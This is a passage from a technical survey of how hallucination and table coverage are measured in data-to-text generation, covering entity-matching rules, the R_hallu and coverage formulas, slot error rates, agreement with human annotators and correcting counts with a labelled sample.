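
Mention accuracy is a stricter test than measuring coverage requires. If a text refers to someone once by name and three times by pronoun, finding the name is enough to mark the record as covered. However, mention accuracy does not show how the matcher behaves when the text omits an entity, and the 2024 paper found that only about half of the omissions the matcher reported were real. The scores also cannot be compared with scores for the simpler rules of Liu and colleagues, which nobody seems to have run on the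 same annotations.

### Aliases, abbreviations and tolerances in newer work

Newer matchers often arrange their rules in order of strictness. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the people, places and events behind personal reminiscences, uses four levels:

- The names are identical apart from capitals and surrounding spaces.
- One name is a listed Wikidata alias of the other, as with "NYC" and "New York City".
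- One name contains the other, as with "Pearl Harbor" and "Attack on Pearl Harbor".
- The names share at least half of their distinct words.

The containment rule works in both directions, so a mention may be longer than the record. The word-sharing rule is so loose that it matches "United States Army" with "United States Navy", because they share two of four distinct words. The benchmark's main score for open-ended answers counts only identical names and aliases as matches. That seems a good choice for measuring hallucination too, with the looser levels reported separately to show how much the total depends on them.

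Aliases would be easy to add for WikiPerson, because its tables come from Wikidata, which lists alternative names for most entries. Wikidata also records the word for a country's inhabitants, which would connect "American" to "United States", and neither addition needs a trained model.

Some abbreviations are regular enough to match with rules. Katwe and colleagues expand acronyms, so that "WHO" matches "World Health Organization". *O-Funnel* (2026), which matches the names of data fields rather than their values, recognises initials ("pin" for "personal identification number"), shortened words ("descr" for "description") and words with their vowels removed. It is designed to give no credit to short words that only look alike, such as "title" and "total".

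Katwe and colleagues accept numbers that differ by up to 5%, which allows for rounding, and numbers that follow from others by arithmetic. Accepting arithmetic would be useful for biographies. For example, if a text gives Murray's age at death as 77, this is correct according to the two dates in his table, but exact matching would count it as a hallucination. However, a table with many numbers has many sums and differences, and some will equal an invented number by chance. A program that treated years as ordinary quantities would also match 1914 to 1969, because the gap is less than 3% of either number. Katwe and colleagues compare dates separately, using a calendar, but they count a number as matched if any one of their comparisons succeeds.

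Approximate matching can add little. *Who Gets Named* (2026) examines how often language models' answers name individual professionals, partly by comparing the answers with a list of names. Allowing approximate matches raised the rate in the Baltic sample from 12.69% to 13.97% and changed nothing in the other three markets. The list still missed one person whom 19 answers had clearly named. A dictionary of names drawn from the texts themselves, used to find more people, added 86 names, all of them spurious.

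### Embeddings and language models

An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A program can then compare "American" and "United States" without a shared word or an alias. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) measures how often different methods pick the right counterpart for a name from a set of records. The table gives the methods' accuracy, in percent, on voter records, a set of names called ParaNames, and place names from GeoNames.

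| Method | Voter records | ParaNames | GeoNames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.6 | 67.4 | 73.1 |
| Shared character sequences | 96.5 | 29.4 | 49.6 |
| Jaro-Winkler string similarity | 91.6 | 31.0 | 47.4 |
| Weighted combination of methods | 97.8 | 73.6 | 81.2 |

Embeddings work far better than comparing character sequences when the same thing has quite different names, including names in different languages. Comparing character sequences works better on the voter records. According to the paper, embeddings are sometimes wrong with high confidence about strings that differ by only a few typing errors. Combining the two methods with a model that processes both names together works best on all three sets.

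Those results cover only names that have a matching record. Hallucination detection depends on identifying names that have none. The nearest record to "Oakwood Cemetery" might be "Jackson, Tennessee", and the program needs a similarity threshold to reject it. Embeddings are risky here because a plausible invention is similar in meaning to the correct value, as when both are cemeteries or both are years. Katwe and colleagues use embeddings only to compare relations, with a fairly high threshold of 0.85, and match entities only exactly or by acronym.

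A language model can instead judge each pair of names. In *Debate to Align* (2026), which matches entries between databases, one model compares only names, allowing for aliases, translations, abbreviations, nicknames and historical names. It could match "Tom" to "Thomas" without a dictionary entry. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) prompts a model to judge whether two facts refer to the same thing, ignoring differences in wording, structure and specificity. Ignoring specificity would let "1894" match the full date of birth. But the model might also accept "Jackson, Tennessee" as support for "Tennessee" in the text, even when the text means the state Murray represented.

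Checking matches with a model need not take much computation. Murray's biography has 21 entities and his table has 13 records, which makes 273 possible pairs. If the simple rules run first, only the five unaligned entities need a second check, and a model could compare each of them with the whole table in one query. This would remove many false alarms from nationalities and partial dates. It would not catch the false match between the town of Union and Union University, because the rules would already have aligned that entity and it would not be passed to the model.

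## Turning matches into coverage and hallucination rates

Matching produces a list of covered records and a list of unaligned entities for each text. Liu and colleagues turn these lists into two scores for a whole set of texts.

### The two formulas

Suppose there are N tables with one text each. For table number j, let p_j be the share of its records that the text covers, n_j the number of unaligned entities in the text, and l_j the length of the text in tokens. Then table coverage and the unaligned-entity rate are:

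P_cover = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N

R_hallu = (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_N) / (l_1 + l_2 + … + l_N)

Liu and colleagues write the second denominator as N × L, where L is the average text length. This gives the same total.

BART's biography of Murray covers 12 of his 13 records, so its p is 0.923. The text has 93 tokens when split at spaces, and five of its entities are unaligned, so its hallucination rate is 5/93, or 0.054. A tokeniser that separates every bracket and comma would produce 97 tokens, and one that splits rare names into pieces would produce more. Either would lower the rate for the same text.

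The two formulas also average differently. P_cover gives every table the same weight, regardless of its size. If one text covers both records of a two-record table and another covers five records out of ten, P_cover is 75%, although the two texts together cover only seven of the twelve records (58%). R_hallu pools all the texts before dividing, so a long text has more influence than a short one.

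### A rate per token, not a share of entities

R_hallu is the number of unaligned entities per token, counting ordinary words as well as entities. BART's rate of 0.099 on the WikiPerson test set therefore means about one unaligned entity for every ten tokens, not that 9.9% of its entities are unaligned. BART's texts average 81.6 tokens, so each contains about eight unaligned entities on average.

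In the Murray biography, five of the 21 entities (24%) are unaligned, but the hallucination rate is only 0.054. Even if all 21 were unaligned, the rate would be 0.23. If BART's other texts are equally dense with names, a rate of 0.099 means that about 44% of their entities are unaligned. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on one biography, but the true share must be well above 9.9%.

Multiplying the rate by the average length also changes how the systems compare. In the table below, PG-Net is an older kind of network that can copy words from its input, and the Transformer was not pretrained. The last system is a version of BART that first plans which records go in which sentence.

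| System | P_cover | R_hallu | Tokens per text | Unaligned entities per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Net | 88.6% | 0.091 | 59.1 | 5.4 |
| Transformer | 89.7% | 0.093 | 63.4 | 5.9 |
| BART | 98.3% | 0.099 | 81.6 | 8.1 |
| BART with augmented plans | 99.7% | 0.006 | 39.7 | 0.2 |

BART's rate is only 9% higher than PG-Net's, but a reader of one BART text meets 50% more unaligned entities.

### Dividing by entities or by texts

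Summarisation researchers often divide by the number of entities instead. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) defines "precision-source" as the share of a summary's entities that have a match in the source document. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share with no match.

Their matching is looser than Liu and colleagues' because one shared word is enough for a match, provided it isn't a stop word. "Oakwood Cemetery" would match a table that listed Hollywood Cemetery, since both names contain "Cemetery". They also ignore dates, times and numbers. The Murray biography has 15 entities under these rules, three of them unaligned, so its precision-source is 80%, compared with 76% under Liu and colleagues' rules.

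Nan and colleagues report both an average over summaries and a pooled figure. For BART on XSUM, a set of one-sentence news summaries, the average is 93.9% and the pooled figure is 93.6%, so the choice made little difference there.

An entity share has its own weakness because it depends on how often a text repeats supported names. If BART had written "Murray" all four times it wrote "he", the biography would have 25 entities, and the unaligned share would fall from 24% to 20% even though the facts were the same. Zhao and colleagues, who score answers based on retrieved documents, avoid this by counting each distinct entity once.

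Three annotators also checked every claim in the answers. The same method usually does better on both entity precision and the rate of unsupported claims, but not always. With Self-RAG, in which the model criticises its own drafts, Qwen3-14B in thinking mode had slightly higher entity precision than Qwen3-8B (81.9% against 81.3%) but also more unsupported claims (31.2% against 28.1%).

Lamelas instead reports the percentage of texts that contain at least one entity absent from the input. This measure suits an editor who has to reread or discard every faulty text, but longer texts have more chances to include such an entity. Lamelas's small models often wrote much more than they were given, which Lamelas considers part of the reason for their higher hallucination scores.

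This percentage is also not very informative when errors are common. If unaligned entities occurred at random, with an average of m per text, the share of texts with at least one would be 1 − e^(−m). That share would be 99.5% for PG-Net and 99.97% for BART, even though PG-Net averages about five unaligned entities per text and BART about eight. For BART with augmented plans, it would be 21%. The real shares are probably somewhat lower, since errors tend to cluster in the harder tables.

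The choice of denominator can even reverse a ranking. Imagine that systems A and B each write ten texts from the same ten tables:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 500 |
| Entities | 60 | 50 |
| Unaligned entities | 6 | 10 |
| Texts with an unaligned entity | 6 | 3 |
| **R_hallu** | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| **Unaligned share of entities** | 10% | 20% |
| **Share of texts with an unaligned entity** | 60% | 30% |

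B has the lower R_hallu because it uses many more ordinary words, and fewer of its texts contain errors because the errors are concentrated in three of them. But a name in B's texts is twice as likely to be unaligned as one in A's, and B produces more unaligned entities in total. A is therefore the better choice for a reader who needs to trust individual names. R_hallu works best for comparing systems that write at similar length and in a similar style.

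### Slot error rate

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems use a score that combines omissions and additions. The input to such a system is a list of slots with values, such as a restaurant's area or price range, so a slot is much like a table record. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wen, Gašić and colleagues, 2015) defines the slot error rate as the number of missing and redundant slots divided by the number of slots in the input. The paper's inputs averaged about two slots, so one omission would often mean an error rate of 50%.

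Wen and colleagues generated many candidate sentences and subtracted a large multiple of the error rate from each one's score, so the faulty ones ranked last. Errors were easy to count because the sentences contained placeholders in place of most values. This method did not work for yes-or-no slots, such as whether a hotel allows dogs, because they have no placeholder.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, count wrong values separately:

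slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots

They applied it to restaurant descriptions, using search patterns for the possible values of each slot. In one example, the data place a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside, but a human writer put it in the city centre. Entity matching would count this one wrong value as a missing riverside record and, if the recogniser marked "city centre", also as an unaligned entity.

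The slot error rate combines different kinds of error, so it can hide which kind a system makes. The simplest version of Dušek and colleagues' generator had a slot error rate of 15.94%, of which 15.77 points were omissions and only 0.06 were additions. BART on WikiPerson mostly makes additions. If each unaligned entity counts as an added slot, the Murray biography has a slot error rate of (1 + 5)/13, or 46%, but the rate alone doesn't show that five of the six errors are additions. The rate can also exceed 100%, because a text can add more slots than the table contains.

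Slots work well when the possible attributes form a short, fixed list. The patterns would miss an invented claim about who founded Cotto because there is no slot for founders. Entity matching, though, could at least find the founder's name.

### A composite index

The index that Katwe and colleagues proposed in September 2026 combines scores for entities, relations (subject, verb and object) and quantities. Each score compares the generated summary with both the source and a reference summary. The index is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one low score pulls the index down sharply.

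The program computes the entity score from five quantities. The two desirable ones measure the overlap between source, reference and summary, and the overlap between reference and summary. The other three are meant to capture invented entities, entities that the reference left out, and entities that the summary lost. The program raises e to the power of each quantity, then divides the sum of the two desirable exponentials by the sum of all five.

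This formula behaves strangely. Suppose the source, the reference and the summary contain exactly the same entities. Both desirable quantities are then 1, as they should be. But the formula for entities that the reference left out measures the whole overlap between source and summary, so it also gives 1, and the formula for lost entities gives 0.5. The score of this perfect summary is

2e / (2e + e^0 + e^1 + e^0.5) = 0.50

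If the summary had the same number of entities but all of them were invented, it would score 0.30. Under the formula Katwe and colleagues printed, no text can score above 0.64, because the desirable quantities cannot exceed 1 and the others cannot fall below 0. Yet they give an entity score of 0.92 in one of their worked examples.

The index's headline result is a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of 16 summarisation systems, averaged over consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Its correlation with consistency alone, the rating closest to faithfulness, is 0.25, and only 0.08 for individual summaries. The relation score correlates better with consistency (0.51). The index is therefore a weak measure of hallucination, and it also needs a trustworthy reference, which WikiPerson often lacks.

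### Why coverage must accompany the hallucination rate

"Tom J. Murray was a politician" contains no unaligned entity, so its hallucination rate is zero, but it covers only one of the 13 records in his table. A system can lower its hallucination rate by writing less, which shows up as low coverage.

BART with augmented plans passes this test, since it has the lowest hallucination rate in Liu and colleagues' comparison and covers 99.7% of the records. PG-Net's small advantage over BART is less impressive, because PG-Net omits about 11% of the records and BART omits less than 2%. Good results on both scores don't guarantee a good text. A program that printed the table's values separated by commas would have full coverage and few or no unaligned entities.

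Liu and colleagues do not combine the two scores. Someone who wants a single number could take the F1 of entity precision and coverage, which for the Murray biography would combine 0.76 and 0.92 into 0.83. R_hallu cannot replace entity precision in this formula, because it is a rate per token, so 1 minus R_hallu is not the share of entities that are correct. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which evaluates a small research assistant that cites its sources, multiplies the share of supported claims by the share of expected sources it cited. A product is stricter than F1. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 have a product of 0.45 but an F1 of 0.64.

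### Precision without coverage in recent models

In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (June 2026) tested how much it matters to leave out a coverage score when evaluating recent language models. The study uses timing data from Formula 1 races. For each strategic decision, a program derives a list of facts from the data, such as the lap on which a driver stopped, the change of tyres and the finishing position. A model receives the data and explains the decision in English, Spanish or Portuguese. A second language model then extracts the claims from the explanation, and a program checks them against the data.

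Precision is the share of claims that the data support. Recall, which corresponds to table coverage, is the share of the listed facts that the explanation states correctly. Santillana built 7,253 such tasks from 157 races and compared the models on a sample of 207. The Portuguese results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
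| gpt-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

The most precise model, grok-4.3, covers less than half of the facts and has the lowest F1. The highest F1, by a wide margin, belongs to claude-sonnet-4-6, even though it is the least precise model. Multiplying precision by recall would rank the models in the same order.

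However, grok-4.3 leads in precision by only 0.001, and it comes last only in Portuguese. In English it made about twice as many claims per text and had the highest F1 of these six models, 0.858. The English comparison is uneven, though, because a content filter blocked about a third of the inputs for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

The weather results are better evidence for the general point. Santillana gave five of the models records from the US weather agency, NOAA, containing temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. In English, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest precision (0.864) but by far the highest F1 (0.857), because it covered 85% of the facts and no other model covered more than 51%. In Portuguese, however, the same model had both the lowest precision and the lowest coverage.

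To test whether the models left facts out because the prompt hadn't asked for all of them, Santillana repeated the English Formula 1 test with a prompt that asked for every fact the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and grok-4.3's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. Santillana concludes that the original prompt did not cause the low coverage. But such a large drop after a request for more facts raises doubts about the scoring. Santillana reports that failed claim extractions sometimes counted as zero coverage, and that this reversed one ranking until a second scoring run corrected it.

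No human judges checked the scores. GPT-5.5 rated 120 explanations as an independent judge, and its ratings correlated moderately (0.55) with the automatic faithfulness score. Replacing the original claim extractor with DeepSeek-V3.2 did not change the ranking of the systems. The ranking therefore probably doesn't depend on one extractor, but both extractors could make the same mistakes.

The check also covers only certain types of claim. One model named Verstappen as the teammate protected by a defensive move and said the move had helped him in the title fight. The data contained neither his name nor anything about the title, but the explanation still received a perfect precision score because the extractor had no category for such claims. The simpler method, entity matching, has an advantage here because it would count "Verstappen" as unaligned if the recogniser marked the name.

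### When a text should leave records out

Full coverage is the right goal if someone has already chosen what the text should say. A dialogue system receives only the slots it has to convey, so every omission is an error. WikiPerson is similar, because its builders removed the records that the articles did not mention. Liu and colleagues cite WebNLG as a dataset where the text should express every record, and WikiBio as one where it should summarise the important ones.

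For long sources, high coverage would usually be a fault. In *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the systems summarised inputs of several thousand words and mentioned only about 5% to 11% of the entities in the source. Such low coverage is expected because a typical abstract has about 200 words.

In such a task, F1 can be higher for the system that hallucinates more. Alambo and colleagues compared BigBird and LED, two models designed for long documents. In their basic versions, 34.3% of BigBird's entities and 59.4% of LED's occurred in the source. BigBird mentioned slightly more of the source's entities, 9.3% against 6.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of each model's two percentages and depends mainly on the smaller one, so BigBird had the higher F1 (14.6 against 12.1).

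One solution is to use a reference text to determine what matters. Nan and colleagues measure the share of the reference summary's entities that the generated summary also mentions, which was about 80% for BART on XSUM. For tables, a program could count only the records that the reference mentions. Unsupported additions in the reference would not affect the score, because they match no record. But if the reference's writer had left out something important, the generated text could omit it too without lowering its score.

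People who know the subject can also list the records that a text must include. P_cover gives Murray's date of birth the same weight as an odd record that describes him as an instance of the Democratic National Convention, though most biographers would consider the date of birth more important. Equal weighting is a more serious problem in finance. Katwe and colleagues describe a bank's results that include revenue, interest income and $1.5 billion set aside for bad loans. A summary that gave the first two correctly but omitted the third would contain no false statement, and in a table with dozens of figures, the omission would lower its coverage by only a few points. The summary would fail if the bad-loan figure were on a list of required records.

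## How well the counts agree with human judges

People can check the program's labels for records and entities by reading the table and the text. Liu and colleagues ran two studies with human annotators. In one, annotators checked the program's labels and agreed with nearly all of them. In the other, annotators marked every hallucinated word themselves and found many that the program had not reported.

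### Checking the program's labels

Liu and colleagues took 400 table-text pairs from WikiPerson: 100 reference texts from the training data, and 100 outputs each from PG-Net, the Transformer and BART. Three annotators judged whether the text covered each table record and whether each entity the program had labeled as hallucinated really was. The program's labels matched the annotators' majority vote for 95.2% of the records and 93.7% of those entities.

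Liu and colleagues call both figures accuracy, but the 93.7% is precision, because the annotators judged only entities that the program had flagged. It could be just as high if the program had missed half of the hallucinations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they also ran the word-marking study. The annotators presumably knew that the program had flagged every entity they saw, which may have inclined them to agree with it.

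At the average rates for these four groups of texts, 400 texts contain about 2,800 unaligned entities, of which about 175 would be false alarms. With that many entities, sampling error should move the 93.7% figure by only about a point, or somewhat more if the errors cluster in a few texts.

The 95.2% for coverage is a true accuracy, since the annotators judged every record. But it doesn't show that the matching rules do better than calling every record covered. The measure counted about 94% of the records in this sample as covered (the average of 99.3%, 88.6%, 89.7% and 98.3% for the four groups). The annotators disagreed with it on about 4.8% of the records, so they must have judged between 89% and 99% to be covered. A program that called every record covered would have had an accuracy in the same range.

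The error rate of 4.8 per 100 records also gives little information about how reliably the measure detects missing records. The measure reports about six in every 100 records as missing, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the errors are false alarms and how many are undetected omissions. If all 4.8 were false alarms, only 1.2 of the six reported omissions would be real, a precision of 20%. If none were false alarms, all six would be real, but the measure would have failed to detect another 4.8. An even split would give a precision and a recall of 60% each.

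The annotators agreed fairly well with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. This statistic measures agreement among several people, with 0 meaning no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 meaning complete agreement.

### Marking every hallucinated word

The word-marking study covered 100 texts from each of four BART systems that differed mainly in their training. The three annotators independently marked all hallucinated words, not only names. Liu and colleagues averaged the annotators' results instead of taking a vote. The last two columns of the table show the rates multiplied by each system's average text length.

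| System | R_hallu | Hallucinated words (human) | Unaligned entities per text | Hallucinated words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.099 | 20.9% | 8.1 | 17.1 |
| BART with plans | 0.053 | 15.3% | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| BART trained without tables | 0.029 | 12.0% | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| BART with augmented plans | 0.006 | 8.1% | 0.2 | 3.2 |

The measure and the annotators rank the systems in the same order, but the measure shows a larger improvement. From the first system to the last, R_hallu falls by 94% and the human figure by only 61%. Four texts from the best system contain about one unaligned entity in total, but about 13 hallucinated words. R_hallu alone would suggest that hallucination had almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues claim a reduction of about 60%, which fits the human figure.

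The four points lie close to a straight line:

hallucinated words (%) ≈ 7.7 + 136 × R_hallu

The slope means that each additional unaligned entity comes with about 1.4 hallucinated words, which is plausible because many names have more than one word. The intercept means that a system with no unaligned entities would still have hallucinated nearly 8% of its words. If the line is right, unaligned entities account for about two-thirds of BART's hallucinated words (13.4 points out of 20.9) but only a tenth of the best system's (0.8 out of 8.1). The measure would then miss a larger share of the errors in better systems.

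But four points prove very little, since two random rankings of four systems agree completely once in 24 tries. The usual 95% interval for the intercept runs from 5.9% to 9.6%, and even that assumes the relation is a straight line. All four systems are versions of one model, tested on one dataset, so a different model could lie well off the line. The averages also don't show whether the measure can identify a single system's worst texts.

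Some of the 8% may come from the annotators, whose kappa was 0.52, clearly lower than in the check of the program's labels. They marked about 14% of the words on average, so a kappa of 0.52 means that when one annotator marked a word, each of the others also marked it about 59% of the time (0.14 + 0.52 × 0.86). Because Liu and colleagues averaged the results, a word that only one of the three marked counted as a third of a hallucinated word. A majority vote would probably have given lower figures. The intercept is therefore evidence that the measure misses errors, but it is not a good estimate of how many.

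### Human ratings of WebNLG texts

Faille and colleagues compared their matcher with human ratings of far more systems. Their main score is the share of the input's entities that the matcher finds in the text, which is close to table coverage. They applied it to the outputs of 25 systems from the WebNLG challenges, two competitions in turning triples into text. The organisers of the challenges had already collected the human ratings.

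In 2017, raters scored 223 texts from each of nine systems on a scale of 1 to 3 for how well the meaning matched the data. In 2020, raters scored 178 texts from each of 16 systems on a scale of 0 to 100 for each of three content criteria. Data coverage is whether the text includes every property in the input, relevance is whether it includes only those properties, and correctness is whether it gives them the right subjects and objects.

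The 2021 paper reports correlations only for texts in which the matcher missed at least one entity (822 from 2017 and 470 from 2020). The appendix to Faille's thesis gives the correlations for all texts.

| Human rating | Entity score, texts with an undetected entity | Entity score, all texts | BLEU, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, 2017 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Correctness, 2020 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
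| Data coverage, 2020 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Relevance, 2020 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

For 2020, the restriction makes the entity score look better than it is on a whole set of outputs. For 2017, the all-text correlation is higher, probably because the older systems varied so much. Their average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.97, and around 40% of the rated texts had an undetected entity. In 2020 only about one text in six did, and the measure could not rank the other five because they all had a perfect score.

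Rank correlations, which use only the order of the scores, are even lower for 2020, at 0.33 for correctness, 0.38 for data coverage and 0.26 for relevance. This suggests that a few very bad texts probably raise the ordinary correlations a good deal. Better systems produce fewer such texts, so the ordinary correlations would probably be weaker for 2026 systems.

The entity score still beats BLEU in every row. For data coverage it also beats every other automatic score in the 2020 comparison, including BLEURT (0.47), which was trained on human ratings. BLEURT does better on correctness (0.53) and relevance (0.48). The entity score does worst on relevance, the rating closest to hallucination. This is expected, because it checks only for the input's entities and ignores anything the text adds. These correlations are therefore evidence about coverage, but little evidence about R_hallu.

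Faille and colleagues also read the texts on which the score and the raters disagreed most. In 11 of them, the raters gave high scores and the entity score was low. Ten of these texts did omit entities, and the other was garbled. One text about the song "Mermaid" by the band Train left out both of its genres, its running time and its writer, Espen Lind. It also mangled the title of the preceding song, "This'll Be My Year". The raters gave the text 99.3 out of 100 for data coverage, while the matcher found only 29% of the entities.

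The opposite disagreement was more common, with 61 cases in which the raters rated the text poorly but the entity score was above 0.9. Seven of these texts were correct, so the raters were wrong. Nearly all the others had faults that a search for the input's entities cannot detect, although in three the matcher had overlooked a missing entity. A very low score is therefore fairly good evidence that a text is faulty, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

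### False alarms in good and bad systems

Faille and colleagues checked by hand the entities that the matcher had reported as missing from the outputs of five systems from 2020, because a correlation doesn't show how often the matcher is right about an individual entity.

| System | Texts with an undetected entity | False alarms among the undetected entities checked |
|---|---|---|
| RALI | 3% | 100% |
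| Huawei | 4% | 81% |
| FBConvAI | 9% | 52% |
| bt5 | 20% | 49% |
| Orange | 48% | 13% |

RALI builds its texts with rules and seldom leaves anything out. The matcher flagged 51 of its 1,779 texts, all of them wrongly. The mistakes involved only nine different entities, which recurred in the test data and which RALI wrote in ways the matcher failed to recognise.

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how many texts have false alarms and how many have real omissions. The estimate is rough because one column counts texts and the other counts entities. False alarms affect about 3% of RALI's and Huawei's texts, 5% of FBConvAI's, 10% of bt5's and 6% of Orange's. Real omissions vary much more, from none of RALI's texts to about 41% of Orange's. So the raw figures correctly identify Orange as a bad system, but most of the omissions reported for RALI and Huawei are the matcher's mistakes.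 The 13% for Orange may be too low, because the sample for the weaker systems deliberately included texts with three or five undetected entities, where real omissions are more likely.

The researchers checked hallucinations similarly, by reading the texts that the entity linker had flagged for containing names with no counterpart in the input. They confirmed hallucinations in all 288 flagged texts from Orange and 99 of 117 from NILC, another weak system, but in only 17 of 36 from bt5 and 11 of 17 from FBConvAI. For all the 2020 systems together, they confirmed 536 of 586, or 91%. That is close to Liu and colleagues' 93.7%, but more than half of the confirmed texts came from Orange, and without it the figure is 83%.

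Precision did not exactly follow system quality. Huawei had only 48 flagged texts, and 47 of them contained a hallucination. Some of these percentages are also less reliable because the same names recur across texts. The 36 flagged texts from bt5 involved only three different names, so one wrong link repeated in many texts could account for most of its false alarms.

Faille's thesis includes a cleaner comparison, because only the inputs change while the generator and matcher stay the same. The generator was BART, trained on WebNLG. Some inputs came from WebNLG and others from KELM, a collection of Wikidata triples that BART had not seen in training. Three students checked texts in which the matcher had reported at least one omission.

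| Inputs | Texts flagged by the matcher | Flagged texts with a real omission | Flagged texts with an omission or a distorted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, training part | 16% | 23% | 34% |
| WebNLG, test part | 54% | 62% | 93% |
| KELM | 93% | 81% | 97% |

BART made few mistakes on inputs it had already seen, and only 34% of the matcher's reports there were correct. On KELM, BART made mistakes in most texts, and 97% of the reports were correct. The matcher may also have made different errors on KELM's names, but this can hardly explain such a large difference.

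### Why precision falls as systems improve

The reason is that false alarms come from correct text, and a better system writes more of it. Let h be the share of entities that are hallucinated, r the share of these that the measure flags (its recall), and f the share of supported entities that it flags by mistake. Then:

precision = (h × r) / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

Setting r = 0.9 and f = 0.05 roughly reproduces Liu and colleagues' result. With these values, the formula gives a precision of 93% if about 44% of the entities were hallucinated, as the density of names in the Murray biography suggests. The value of r is a guess because nobody measured the recall. In the next table, r and f stay fixed while the generator improves.

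| Hallucinated, per 1,000 entities | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 396 | 28 | 93% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |

The measure makes the same kinds of error at the same rates in every row, but a flagged entity is almost certainly hallucinated in the first row and probably isn't in the last. The measured differences between systems also shrink, as they do with the recogniser's spurious spans. Halving the hallucinated share from 4% to 2% lowers the number of flagged entities by only a fifth.

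More recent systems belong in the lower rows. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets in which people marked hallucinated spans. Its data-to-text part contains 900 texts that language models wrote from structured records, taken from the 2024 dataset RAGTruth. The texts average 182 words, of which annotators marked 7.2, or 4.0%, compared with 20.9% for BART on WikiPerson. If names are hallucinated about as often as other words, the 4.0% rate corresponds to the row with 40 hallucinated entities per 1,000, where more than half of the reports are false. Models have improved since 2024, so the rate is probably lower now on short, simple tables.

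However, the false-alarm rate f can differ from 0.05. In Liu and colleagues' 400 texts, false alarms came to about 0.006 per token (6.3% of an average R_hallu of 0.095). BART with augmented plans, which stuck closely to the table's wording, probably caused fewer, since it had only 0.006 unaligned entities per token in total. A current language model writes more freely, for example using "American" for "United States" or a year instead of a full date, so it would probably cause more false alarms under the same matching rules.

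Trained detectors can have the same problem. Huang and Lane tested one called PsiloQA, and 96% of its training examples contained hallucinations. Its F1 was 0.556 on a question-answering set in which annotators had marked a third of the words, but only 0.089 on the data-to-text set, where it flagged far too much text.

### Correcting the count with a labelled sample

Precision depends on the system under test, so a figure from 2021 doesn't carry over to a new generator. A small labelled sample of the new texts is a better guide. The sample has to include unflagged entities as well as flagged ones:

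1. Run the measure and divide the entities into flagged and unflagged.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, and mix the two so that the annotators cannot tell which entities the program flagged.
3. Ask several people to judge each entity against the table.
4. Calculate p, the share of sampled flagged entities that are hallucinated, and m, the share of sampled unflagged entities that are hallucinated.

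If there are F flagged and U unflagged entities altogether, the corrected count is:

F × p + U × m

Suppose a new system's texts contain 20,000 entities, and the program flags 800 of them. The annotators judge 200 flagged entities and find that 120 are hallucinated, so p is 0.6. They also judge 400 unflagged entities and find four hallucinations, so m is 0.01. The corrected count is 800 × 0.6 + 19,200 × 0.01 = 480 + 192 = 672.

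With n flagged and k unflagged entities in the samples, the standard error is:

√(F² × p(1 − p)/n + U² × m(1 − m)/k)

The standard error is about 99, so a 95% interval, the estimated count plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 477 to 867 hallucinated entities, or 2.4% to 4.3% of all entities. The program's raw count of 800 lies inside this interval because its false alarms and misses partly cancel. But the sample shows that about 40% of the program's individual reports of hallucinations are wrong, which matters to anyone who acts on them.

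Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, because each hallucination in that sample represents 48 in the full set. Doubling the flagged sample to 400 would narrow the margin only from 195 to 191, while tripling the unflagged sample to 1,200 would narrow it to about 121. The formula is also rather crude when the unflagged sample contains so few hallucinations. An exact binomial interval for m runs from 0.3% to 2.5%, so the program could have missed about 50 to 490 hallucinations.

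Entities from the same text are not independent, and the same name may recur in many texts, as RALI's nine did. The interval from the formula is then too narrow. One remedy is to sample whole texts and recalculate the corrected count many times, each time drawing texts at random with replacement from the sample. The spread of the results gives the interval. Annotators who read whole texts can also mark unsupported content that the recogniser missed, which a sample of entities leaves out. This is practical on a small scale. Faille's three students took 587 hours over 12,886 short texts, or a little under three minutes per text, so 200 texts would take one person about nine hours.

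It may be tempting to save this work by borrowing error rates from another study. If q is the share of entities that the program flags, the true share would be:

h = (q − f) / (r − f)

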